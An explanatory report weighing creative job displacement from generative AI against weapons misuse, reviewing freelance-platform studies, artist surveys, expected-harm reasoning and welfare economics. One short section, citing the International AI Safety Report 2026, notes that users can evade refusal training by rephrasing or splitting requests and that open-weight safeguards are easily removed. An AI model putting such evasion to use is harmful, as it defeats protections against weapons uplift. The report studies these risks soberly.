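# Creative job displacement and weapons misuse: which is the larger harm from generative AI?

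## What is being compared?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music, video or code on request, after training on large collections of existing work. This report compares two of the many harms that critics attribute to them. The first is that a client who once hired an illustrator, a translator or a composer can now use a model's output instead, and the creative worker loses the fee. The second is that someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon may be able to get advice from the same systems. Creative workers are already losing fees, one commission at a time, while the weapon may never exist but could kill a great many people if it does.

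Some writers already rank harms of these two kinds. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argued that the "greatest immediate risk" from AI may be its risk to people at work, ahead of the harmful outputs and existential threats that safety researchers usually study. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, began their list of risks with bioterrorism and put mass unemployment among the side effects of competition between companies. Such rankings are hard to compare because writers mean different things by "harm" and "larger".

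### How a model learns from creative work and competes with it

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how a language model is trained. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). A training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. In the Office's example, a line from *Pride and Prejudice*, the weights shift slightly to make "people" more likely after "there are few". After an immense number of these adjustments, the weights reflect the patterns of written language, including whatever makes a romance novel read like one.

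Image generators can learn in much the same way from captioned pictures. The makers of one, Stable Diffusion, told the Office that they had trained it on two billion captioned pictures, and the music company Rightsify thought a commercially viable music model would need at least a million songs.

The finished model can then take business from the people whose work went into it. Occasionally it reproduces a work almost word for word, and a reader who has the copy need not buy the original. More often its output copies no particular work but still competes with human work. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, human authors will probably sell fewer of theirs. A model can also imitate one artist's style, which copyright law does not protect as such. In music, AI tracks can reduce what musicians receive from royalty pools, the shared funds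 from which streaming services pay them, since every play of an AI track leaves less for everyone else. The Office's example is a man whom US prosecutors charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows that royalties can be diluted, but it is poor evidence that listeners want AI-generated music.

Meta and other companies objected that a rival work of the same type is ordinary competition, which this part of copyright law does not penalise. The Office disagreed but conceded that this was "uncharted territory". The legal question is of limited use in weighing the harm, because a novelist whose sales fall loses income whoever wins in court. But the buyer has usually saved money, so some of the novelist's loss is a transfer to someone else and not a net loss to society.

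### Why the same model may help with a weapon

A model that trains on a large part of the internet also trains on microbiology, chemistry and engineering. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and harmful ends, so a model can learn material relevant to weapons without anyone adding a weapons manual. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats before training, on the idea that a model never trained on them would lack the knowledge.

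The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concluded that general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. A library can provide some of this too. But an AI system can also combine and interpret scattered information and fit its advice to what one person is trying to do, according to a passage of the report quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

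Developers can leave a model's knowledge of biology intact and train it to refuse dangerous questions. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes a small research version of this procedure. The researchers had a language model turn biomedical texts into roughly 10,000 quiz questions about biological weapons. They paired the questions with ten stock refusals, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", and trained a model on the pairs, adjusting its weights to make refusals more likely. Companies may also add filters that block dangerous questions or answers.

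According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes get around these protections and obtain a harmful answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps. With an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the safeguards are easier to remove and the developer cannot recall the model. The report also records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. This shows that the developers were uncertain, though some people have misread it as a finding that the models are dangerous.

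### The two harms

Displacement means losing paid work, income or a career because a buyer uses AI output instead of a person's work. It includes an illustrator whose commissions stop and a translator who keeps her clients but now corrects machine drafts at a lower rate. It does not include an artist's anger, however justified, at finding his pictures in a training set if he has lost no work or income to AI.

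Weapons information means knowledge or coaching that helps someone make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or explosive weapon. The harm to be weighed is the extra or more severe attacks that result from it. Researchers assess this using the concepts of uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the internet and other existing sources alone. Marginal risk is the part of a risk that exists only because of AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, uses marginal risk to define dangerous capabilities, counting a model's capabilities as dangerous only if access to them significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could attain without the model. If anyone can easily find out how to make some weapon, a chatbot that repeats the method adds very little risk.

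The size of a model's uplift can be a poor guide to the marginal risk it adds. A model might double a novice's score on a test of laboratory methods and add almost no risk, because the novice has no way to obtain the pathogen. A modest uplift might add considerable risk if it helped with the one step where most plots fail.

The comparison also needs the right baseline, which is a world without generative AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead measures marginal risk against "existing models or other technologies". That suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it could miss the total effect on society, because ten successive models could each add a little risk to the one before and together add a lot. Displacement should be measured against a world without generative AI too. If an illustrator loses work because a magazine closed for lack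 of advertisers, that loss should not be counted as harm from generative AI.

A public database, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), keeps the two harms in separate entries. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, built it from 1,725 risks that they found in 74 earlier frameworks. The current wording is in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where the creative harm falls under entry 6.3, "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", and the weapons harm under entry 4.3, "Cyberattacks, weapons development or use and mass harm". In an earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the team spelled out the mechanism behind the creative entry: models may turn out synthetic replacements for creators' work faster than any human could, and put the creators' income at risk. (That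 edition numbers the weapons entry 4.2.)

Both entries are broader than the question. Entry 6.3 covers computer code and inventions as well as art, music and writing, and it includes the risk of culture becoming more uniform. Entry 4.3 includes malware and autonomous weapons. This report compares only the displacement of creative workers, including any damage to culture that follows from it, with the provision of information that helps people make or use the physical weapons listed above. It leaves out general job loss and inequality (6.2), fraud (4.2) and disinformation (4.1), which have their own entries in the repository.

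The 2024 edition also reports that 57% of the source frameworks mentioned the weapons entry and 35% mentioned the creative one. These figures count mentions, so they don't rank the two harms. Slattery and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to set priorities add expert ratings.

### Four meanings of "larger"

Someone who calls one harm larger may be talking about the harm done so far, the expected harm per year, the worst possible harm, or the harm that most deserves the next unit of effort. Expected harm is the only one of these that needs a formula. It is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wrote it this way for a single route of misuse:

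expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. AI's contribution is the product of these three factors with AI minus their product without it, summed over all the routes. AI can raise any of the factors by leading more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making a success more destructive. Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to biological weapons, but judged the public evidence too thin to support a number for the danger threshold they wanted to estimate.

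An invented example shows how far the four meanings can diverge. Harm A is a guaranteed loss of 100 units every year. Harm B is a 1% chance each year of losing 20,000 units.

| Meaning of "larger" | Harm A | Harm B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done so far, after ten years | 1,000 | most likely 0 | A |
| Expected harm per year | 100 | 200 | B |
| Worst possible harm in one year | 100 | 20,000 | B |
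| Saved by the next unit of effort, if it prevents 30% of A or cuts B's chance from 1% to 0.9% | 30 | 20 | A |

Harm B has about a 90% chance of causing no loss in ten years, and the chance of at least one disaster reaches 50% only after roughly 69 years. A clean record so far is therefore weak evidence that B is small. It does count against a much higher yearly chance. If that chance were 30%, the probability of ten years without a loss would be below 3%.

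B has the larger expected harm only if its yearly probability is above 0.5%. At 0.3%, its expected harm drops to 60, and A's is larger. Nobody knows the probability of a real attack to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so a ranking by expected harm can depend on a difference that no one can measure.

All of B's expected harm comes from its one bad year in a hundred. The part of a risk that comes from unlikely but extreme outcomes is called tail risk. On average B is twice as bad as A, and in its worst year it is 200 times as bad. Misuse may have a tail like this because, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued, once many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster. But the worst case cannot settle a ranking by itself. People can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, and if we ignored probability, every one of those catastrophes would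 outrank every ordinary loss.

The two harms can also be compared by how much the next unit of effort would reduce each. The essay *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* says that organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, recommend working where you expect the largest marginal impact. That depends on how important a problem is, how easily one can make progress on it, and how much attention it has already had. In the table, A ranks higher on this measure, although B has twice the expected harm, only because the example assumes that the same effort prevents more of A's harm. If that effort could halve the chance of B, it would save 100 units and B would rank higher.

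The example's use of "units" also assumes, without argument, that lost commissions and lost lives can be measured on one scale.

### Keeping the two sides alike

Creative workers are a small part of the workforce that AI may affect, so their displacement can only be a fraction of the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects automation to reach a wide range of cognitive tasks, especially in knowledge work, and notes that economists disagree about how much employment and wages will suffer. The evidence it had, all from before December 2025, showed no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

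Weapons information is likewise one kind of misuse among several. The same survey lists fraud, blackmail, sexual imagery made without consent, manipulation of opinion and hacking alongside biological and chemical weapons. Some of these already do great damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the damage from cybercrime worldwide before any contribution from AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Only the damage AI adds would count as its harm, but a 5% increase would be $25 billion a year.

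The scope of each category can decide the answer in advance. Comparing creative job losses with all AI misuse, including cybercrime, may well make misuse look like the larger harm before anyone has examined the evidence on biological weapons. Comparing all job losses from AI with weapons information alone makes job losses more likely to look larger. A fair comparison keeps both sides equally broad, either by comparing creative job losses with weapons misuse or by comparing all job losses with all misuse.

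The same goes for the years and countries each side covers, and for benefits. Anyone who subtracts the client's savings from the illustrator's loss should also offset the harm from weapons misuse by the value of the vaccine research that the same biological knowledge makes easier.

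## How much creative work has generative AI displaced?

No one records the commissions that clients decide not to place. When a magazine generates its cover picture with AI, the illustrator who would have drawn it may never learn about the lost job. Researchers therefore rely mostly on freelance contracts, job advertisements, payrolls and creative workers' own reports. Their estimates range from almost no effect to nearly half of illustrators losing work, but they measure different things, so the findings conflict less than they appear to.

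### How the work goes missing

The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, asked illustrators in 2026 whether they had lost work because a client chose generative AI. Of the 549 who responded, 46% said yes, up from 32% the year before. Respondents also reported losses other than missed commissions, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Clients had sent 62% of them AI-generated pictures as part of a brief, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw such a picture. Illustrators who do this still have a client, but they are selling only the last part of a job they used to sell whole. About 31% of respondents had been pressed to accept lower fees, and 27% to deliver faster.

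Work of this kind may also make her worse at her trade. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper about freelancers who increasingly check AI output, argues that the damage can compound. As the market price of a skill falls, freelancers rely on AI to keep up and have less time to learn anything deeply, and their weaker skills then earn them even less. This is an argument about what could happen, and nobody has yet measured how far it has.

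Generative AI can keep people from getting their first creative job. Amber V (2026), in *Background and prop artists, assistant programmers cited as game industry jobs*, reported that the company Hiraku Agent suggested demand may be falling in Japan's video game industry for the basic tasks that studios usually give to less experienced creators. Surveys of working artists would miss people who were never hired because a studio didn't open a junior post.

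The loss is severe for some individuals. The Japanese business site 東洋経済オンライン's *月収45万円が15万円に…WEBライターが"ギュられた"現実* (2026) described a web writer whose monthly income fell from 450,000 yen to 150,000. Cases like this are easy to find but provide very little evidence of how common such losses are.

### What happened on the freelance platforms

Freelance websites are a good place to look for early effects because contracts are short enough for clients to change their minds within weeks, and the site records every payment. Economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used data from Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, and described the results in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. They studied the arrival of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in early 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November. Each time, they compared freelancers whose work the new tools could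 do, such as copyeditors after ChatGPT, with freelancers in fields they expected the tools to affect little, such as data entry and video editing.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. If copyeditors' earnings fall by 8% after the release and data-entry workers' earnings fall by 3%, economists treat the 3% as a decline affecting everyone on the site and attribute the remaining 5 percentage points to AI. This assumes that without AI, both groups' earnings would have changed by the same percentage.

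Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that the exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Image generators and ChatGPT had effects of the same size. These effects are small, but the data covered only the first six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period. The method may also understate the harm. If ChatGPT displaced some data-entry work, or if copyeditors without work began to bid for data-entry jobs, the comparison group did worse too, and the estimate leaves out that part of the harm.

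Within an occupation, freelancers with the strongest records lost more contracts and income than the rest, perhaps because weaker freelancers could now use ChatGPT to produce similar work for less. The size of this gap is less certain. In INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), Hui estimated that monthly income fell by an extra 1.7% for every 1% of higher past earnings. That ratio cannot hold across wide gaps in earnings, because someone who had earned 60% more than a rival would lose everything. *From Producing to Validating* describes the evidence that top freelancers suffered most as only "suggestive", which seems fairer.

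Studies of job advertisements from the same period found much bigger falls. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, cite earlier research that found job posts fell by 21% for writing and coding and by 17% for image creation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling jobs after image generators came out.

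A 21% fall in advertisements and a 2% fall in contracts per freelancer can both be right if the number of active freelancers also fell. The review describes one study in which this happened after ChatGPT's release, with writing and translation jobs falling more than the number of active freelancers. If 100 jobs shared among 100 freelancers became 79 jobs shared among 81, each remaining freelancer would have lost only about 2.5% of her contracts, even though a fifth of the work had gone. Whether this explains the whole gap depends on how each team treated people who stopped bidding, but it is a good reason not to take the smaller figure as the total loss.

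The evidence above is now rather old. More recently, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that content-writing posts on Upwork had fallen over two years at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Substitution is an obvious explanation, since writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, but part of the drop presumably has the same causes as the overall decline. Some creative work has also returned in another form. Among posts asking for AI skills or for someone to improve AI output, demand was already shifting towards creative production early in the study period.

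Most of this research provides little information about the countries to which richer ones outsource cheap design work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Seven of the 11 said AI was replacing work, and six of those seven used it themselves. One designer said AI now takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. The sample is too small to estimate a rate of displacement, but the interviews suggest that learning to use AI does not guarantee that freelancers will keep their work.

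### The Pixiv experiment

The most careful study of illustrators examines Pixiv, the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. In October 2022 a US company released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics. The generator could draw a fine single picture but could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

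Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this technical weakness as a natural experiment. Using the site's complete record of posts, they compared about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Fewer than one in 200 of them took up AI as their main tool. The two groups' output had moved together in the months before the launch. Afterwards, the illustrators posted 10.1% fewer works a month than expected from the trend among comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who regularly linked to sites where they sold their work, and 9.4% among the others.

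The average illustrator on Pixiv posted about 1.6 works a month, so a 10% fall means about one fewer picture every six months. Uploads also do not measure income, since only 2.3% of the illustrators met the study's definition of a commercial creator, and a hobbyist who posts less has lost no paid work.

An artist might also stop posting out of anger, or to keep new pictures out of a training set. Two findings by Kim and colleagues point to competition instead. Viewers bookmarked fewer illustrations after the launch, which matters to artists because some people who bookmark a picture later pay for a subscription. Uploads also fell more among artists who drew the characters that AI users drew most. Fear could explain some of that drop too, since artists who see AI pictures everywhere have more to be afraid of, but it is hard to see why fear would make viewers bookmark fewer pictures.

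The estimate is probably too low, because about a fifth of the comic artists also posted many illustrations, so AI affected part of the comparison group too. But the fall was much larger among the most productive 1% of artists, so Kim and colleagues warn that studies of popular artists may exaggerate the effect on everyone else. Their analysis stops in March 2023. Image generators have since become far better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists may no longer have the protection that made the comparison possible.

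### Jobs and pay across the United States

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little sign of lower earnings among artists in US data from 2017 to 2024. If AI were already ruining creative careers on a large scale, the harm ought to appear in national statistics like these.

Makridis used an index of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with to compare more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, a summary Makridis wrote for the polling company Gallup, gives scores of about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for animators and special effects artists, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. In the government's payroll survey, earnings in the more exposed occupations did slightly better than in the others, but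 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Employment growth was weaker for some exposed occupations in 2023, though this result depended on the details of the method.

Payroll surveys leave out the self-employed, which is a serious omission for artists. Makridis therefore also used the Census Bureau's household survey, which covers freelancers. In that survey, the exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, but the gain faded somewhat in 2024. Their working hours rose from 2022 and stayed up, so their hourly pay may have been falling, which annual earnings would not show.

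A more basic problem is that the index measures exposure to language models. An actor's score of 0.18 does not measure exposure to voice cloning, and the index was not designed to capture how image generators affect painters' commissions. If AI harmed the "less exposed" artists in other ways, comparing the two groups would understate the harm. Makridis's results are good evidence against a general collapse of artists' earnings by 2024, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect.

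More recent employment figures look much worse. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in US creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Losses were comparable only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's total. Written publishing lost more than 70,000.

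Politano calls it "extremely difficult" to prove how many of these job losses AI caused. Media companies say little about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and do not want to weaken their copyrights. Over the same period, Hollywood companies merged, producers moved work abroad, and audiences drifted from films and television to people making videos on social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades. Film employment was already falling fast in 2023, when AI could generate only a few seconds of wobbly video.

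Politano suspects AI mainly because every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. Social media would explain this about as well as AI, since a free video competes more directly with a television series than with a concert. The downturns in graphic design and broadcasting are stronger evidence of AI's effect, because those sectors had been fairly stable before.

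Two days later, Wilkins (2026) reported the same 200,000 jobs but dropped this caution, blaming AI for the damage in the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*.

Job advertisements can also make displacement look smaller than it is. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that US advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart, and concluded that AI was redistributing work, not replacing it. Adobe sells AI tools to creative professionals, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Two counts are too few to distinguish a trend from a seasonal change, and employers can advertise more jobs while employing fewer people if staff are leaving faster.

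### What creative workers report

Surveys give the highest estimates of displacement. They are worth taking seriously because they cover people missing from payroll data and include direct questions about AI.

In the Association of Illustrators' survey, more than half of respondents said their illustration income had fallen over the past 12 months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, over half had lost at least £2,500 in the year, four in ten at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. Of the illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% reported losing work, compared with 36% of the others. According to 新京报, the association warned against blaming AI for everything, because a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets were also hurting illustrators.

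The results of such a survey depend heavily on who answers it. The introduction to the Association of Illustrators' questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, told people that some illustrators were already seeing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of their work, and that it was an important moment to make decision-makers understand. An illustrator who has just lost a client has more reason to respond than one with plenty of work. The title of Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) presents 46% of 549 respondents as 46% of the profession. The rise from 32% to 46% is more persuasive than either figure alone, provided that similar people answered in both years.

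Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe. They recruited most of the artists through social media and asked these recruits for evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Among the respondents, 54% said that AI had reduced their income, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, and 90% said that AI had reduced their opportunities to earn. The gap between 90% and 54% suggests that many artists see the market getting worse before their own income falls.

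But 99% of these artists disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views, and they do not claim to speak for all visual artists. Some respondents' comments also suggest limits to displacement. Publishing clients often forbid AI, one illustrator said that art directors blacklist anyone they catch using it, and another had gained customers who wanted handmade things.

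In a survey by the UK's Association of Photographers, 58% of the roughly 600 respondents, from a membership of 3,000, said they had lost work to generative AI. The average loss they reported was £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Yet the same respondents' incomes had risen by 10% over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). A photographer who loses a job to AI can find another, so her income need not fall even though she lost the fee. Some respondents may also have blamed AI for jobs they would have lost anyway.

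A survey of 1,500 illustrators by the directory Hire an Illustrator also found mixed results. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain and falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025).

A general survey of freelancers is less likely to attract people with a grievance about AI. In June and July 2026, the Japanese Trade Union Confederation surveyed 1,000 freelancers of all kinds about their working lives. Creative workers were the group most likely to say that generative AI had already affected their field, according to the advertising trade site AdverTimes' *業務領域への生成AIの影響「すでにある」各業界のフリーランスでクリエイティブ職がトップに* (2026). An effect can be good or bad, so the survey confirms that creative work is unusually exposed but doesn't measure how much of it has been lost.

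### Translators, musicians, voice actors and novelists

The evidence is thin outside illustration, design and web writing, though among the remaining fields it is best for translation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* groups translators with writers among the clear losers on freelance sites. But machine translation was taking translators' work years before ChatGPT, so some of their losses since 2022 would have happened without generative AI.

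The evidence for the other three professions is mostly testimony. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a report of the same name from a coalition that includes the Independent Society of Musicians, the Society of Authors and the actors' union Equity. The coalition draws on evidence from more than 10,000 British creators and says they are already losing jobs to AI. It is campaigning for stronger protection of creators' rights, and its report is better evidence of how widespread the complaint is than of how much income creators have lost.

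Studies like those of Upwork and Pixiv would be hard to do for voice actors, novelists and musicians. Voice actors work under private contracts that no website records. Novelists and musicians usually lose money through slower sales and smaller royalties, and nobody can identify the readers who bought an AI-generated romance instead. The missing numbers shouldn't be treated as zero or replaced with the illustrators' 46%.

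### Why the numbers disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure the share of people who lost something and others measure the share of income lost, so a high figure and a low one can describe the same market. If 46% of illustrators lose work to AI, and they lose an average of 11% of their income, the profession as a whole loses about 5%, which matches the early Upwork estimate.

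People who leave the occupation also distort the averages. Suppose five illustrators earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000 a year, an average of £30,000. AI then reduces each income by a tenth, and the lowest earner quits. The remaining four earn £31,500 on average, so a survey would report a 5% rise, although the group's total income from illustration has fallen by 16%. A similar effect could explain the rising incomes of photographers and full-time illustrators, and it could affect any national survey that counts people as artists only while they work as artists.

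The best-designed studies are the oldest. The Upwork data end in mid-2023, the Pixiv analysis in March 2023 and Makridis's figures in 2024. Models have improved enormously since then, and clients have had time to get used to them. The newer evidence, such as the fall in content-writing posts and the illustrators' answers in 2026, suggests that losses have grown, but it separates AI from other causes least well.

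### A defensible range

This section estimates the share of creative workers' pay in 2026 that has been lost because of generative AI, without subtracting what buyers have saved. The estimated range is based mostly on evidence from rich countries.

For freelance work close to what the models produce, such as stock illustration, web copy and simple design, a reasonable estimate of the loss is 5% to 20%. The low end is the loss in the early Upwork result, which was still growing when the data ended and is unlikely to have shrunk since. The high end is roughly the fall in job advertisements in the larger of the early studies.

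The illustrators' survey offers a rough check. Taking the lowest amount in each band of losses, the people who could estimate their loss had lost at least £3,500 on average. If that average holds for all of the 46% who lost work, the average loss across all respondents is about £1,600, or 8% of an assumed illustration income of £20,000 a year. Using the lowest amounts understates the losses people reported, but self-selection probably makes the estimate too high.

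For the rest of creative work, including most salaried jobs and live performance, the loss is probably between zero and 5%. The lower bound comes from Makridis. The upper bound is a judgement that allows for AI having caused some of the 200,000 job losses Politano counted. It is hard to argue that AI caused more than half of them. About 170,000 were in film and publishing, so even if AI caused all of the other 30,000, reaching half would require it to have caused about 40% of the film and publishing losses, for which there are strong alternative explanations. A fair range for US payroll jobs lost to AI is therefore from near zero to about 100,000 over the four years.

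Combining the two kinds of work requires guessing their relative size. The table is based on the assumption that the most exposed freelance work makes up a third of all creative pay.

| Kind of creative work | Assumed share of pay | Low estimate of loss | High estimate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work close to what models produce | one third | 5% | 20% |
| All other creative work | two thirds | 0% | 5% |
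| All creative work | | about 2% | 10% |

If the exposed share were a half, the range would be 2.5% to 12.5%, so the guess about that share matters less than the uncertainty about the losses. The range of 2% to 10% is based on platform data from the first year or so of these tools, national pay figures that stop in 2024, and the assumption that later surveys are right about the direction of change but exaggerate its size. It also averages over very different trades, from content writers, who may well have lost more than 10% of their income to AI, to dancers, who have probably lost almost nothing.

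## Who gains when creative workers lose, and what does society lose?

When a client replaces a $500 illustration with a $5 AI picture, the illustrator is $500 poorer and the client is $495 richer. The estimate that creative workers have lost 2% to 10% of their pay to generative AI covers only the workers' losses. To work out what society has lost, an economist also counts the client's saving and whatever other people gain because pictures have become cheap.

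### A market for 1,000 illustrations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 illustrators each sell 50 pictures a year at $500, for a total of $500,000 from 1,000 pictures. An AI company then offers pictures for $5 that buyers like just as much, and every buyer switches.

The illustrators lose $500,000, and their 1,000 buyers save $495 each, or $495,000 in total. At the new price of $5, another 9,000 people buy a picture, such as a café owner who wants a drawing for a menu. They couldn't have paid $500, but they value a picture at $45 on average, so their average gain is $40. This gain, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price, is called consumer surplus. The AI company takes in $50,000 for 10,000 pictures, spends $1 a picture on computing and keeps $40,000.

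| Group | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Illustrators | −$500,000 |
| The 1,000 existing buyers | +$495,000 |
| The 9,000 new users | +$360,000 |
| AI company | +$40,000 |
| Society as a whole | +$395,000 |

The total is positive because new users get pictures they could not afford before. Without these users, the existing buyers' savings and the company's profit on 1,000 pictures would come to $499,000, which is $1,000 less than the illustrators lost, because computing costs $1,000. Nearly all of the illustrators' loss is therefore a transfer to the buyers and the company.

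The table assumes that the illustrators earn nothing in the hours they used to spend drawing. If they find other work that pays $300 for the time each picture took, their loss shrinks to $200,000 and society's gain grows to $695,000.

Economists call such a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the winners could compensate the illustrators in full and still be better off, although nothing in the market makes them do so.

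Some evidence supports the assumption that buyers like the AI version as much. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed other games on its own. In the first of three studies, buyers would pay an average of $0.47 to play an AI-designed game and $0.37 to play a human-designed one. Professional creatives also did worse than the AI, and telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. But people played each game for only about a minute, so the result may not carry over to a novel or a wedding portrait.

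The example also assumes that the 9,000 extra pictures bother nobody. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) drops that assumption in a mathematical model of a content market. In the model, more AI content makes good work harder to find, which hurts every consumer, including those who buy only human work. If consumers are sensitive enough to this clutter, cheaper AI content lowers total welfare even though prices fall. In the example, the gain would disappear if 20,000 people each lost $20 worth of time a year. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish that total welfare has actually fallen.

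### Losses that nobody else gains

Buyers do not gain everything that illustrators lose. If each of the 20 illustrators spends $5,000 on a course to qualify for other work, society uses $100,000 of teaching it would not otherwise have needed. Their skills also go unused until they find that work. The lost value of their art training does not need to be counted separately, because their lower pay in the new job already reflects it.

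These costs are often temporary, but they can last a long time. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, warned that after mass adoption of technologies such as electricity, harm to displaced workers could be "large and persistent". Workers may also start retraining too late because they don't see the loss coming. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the professionals expected their own games to beat the AI's by 17 cents.

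Creative workers may also lose work they enjoy. Nearly nine in ten of the game designers enjoyed the task at least moderately, and 71.5% were willing to pay for a personal link to what they had made. An illustrator who moves to an office job at the same pay may still be worse off because she enjoys the work less, and buyers don't gain the enjoyment she loses.

Risk adds a further loss. An illustrator who earns $40,000 and has a one-in-four chance that AI will halve her income has an expected loss of $5,000. If a given percentage change in income matters equally to her at any income level, a common assumption in economics, she would pay up to about $6,400 a year for full insurance. The extra $1,400 or so is her loss from the risk itself, and nobody else receives it. She can't buy such a policy, because an insurer would face claims from most of the trade at once and could not easily tell whether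 she lost clients to AI or through bad work.

In an ideal market where people can insure against everything, a fall in price moves money from sellers to buyers without making the economy less efficient, so economists can treat it as a pure transfer. When insurance markets are incomplete, price changes also shift risk onto people who cannot protect themselves. In 1986, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved that in such economies, some taxes or subsidies could generally make everyone better off. Their theorem doesn't identify the right tax or prove that a government should keep illustrations at $500.

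### When a dollar matters more to one person than to another

The table counts every dollar equally, but $500 may buy a freelancer's groceries for a month, while a rich shareholder may barely notice it. Economists can correct for this with distributional weights. A simple weight is the average income divided by the person's own income. If the average is $50,000, a dollar counts as $2 for an illustrator who earns $25,000 and as 10 cents for a shareholder who earns $500,000.

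Suppose also that the existing buyers are business owners who earn $100,000 and that the new users have average incomes.

| Group | Weight | Weighted change if illustrators find no other work | Weighted change if they find other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 2 | −$1,000,000 | −$400,000 |
| Existing buyers | 0.5 | +$247,500 | +$247,500 |
| New users | 1 | +$360,000 | +$360,000 |
| AI company's owners | 0.1 | +$4,000 | +$4,000 |
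| Society as a whole | | −$388,500 | +$211,500 |

With weights, the $395,000 gain becomes a $388,500 loss if the illustrators stay idle, but remains a gain if they find reasonable work. The new users' incomes matter almost as much. If the new users are as poor as the illustrators, their weighted gain doubles and the loss in the first column nearly disappears. A weight of 2 would be too high for a well-paid film composer.

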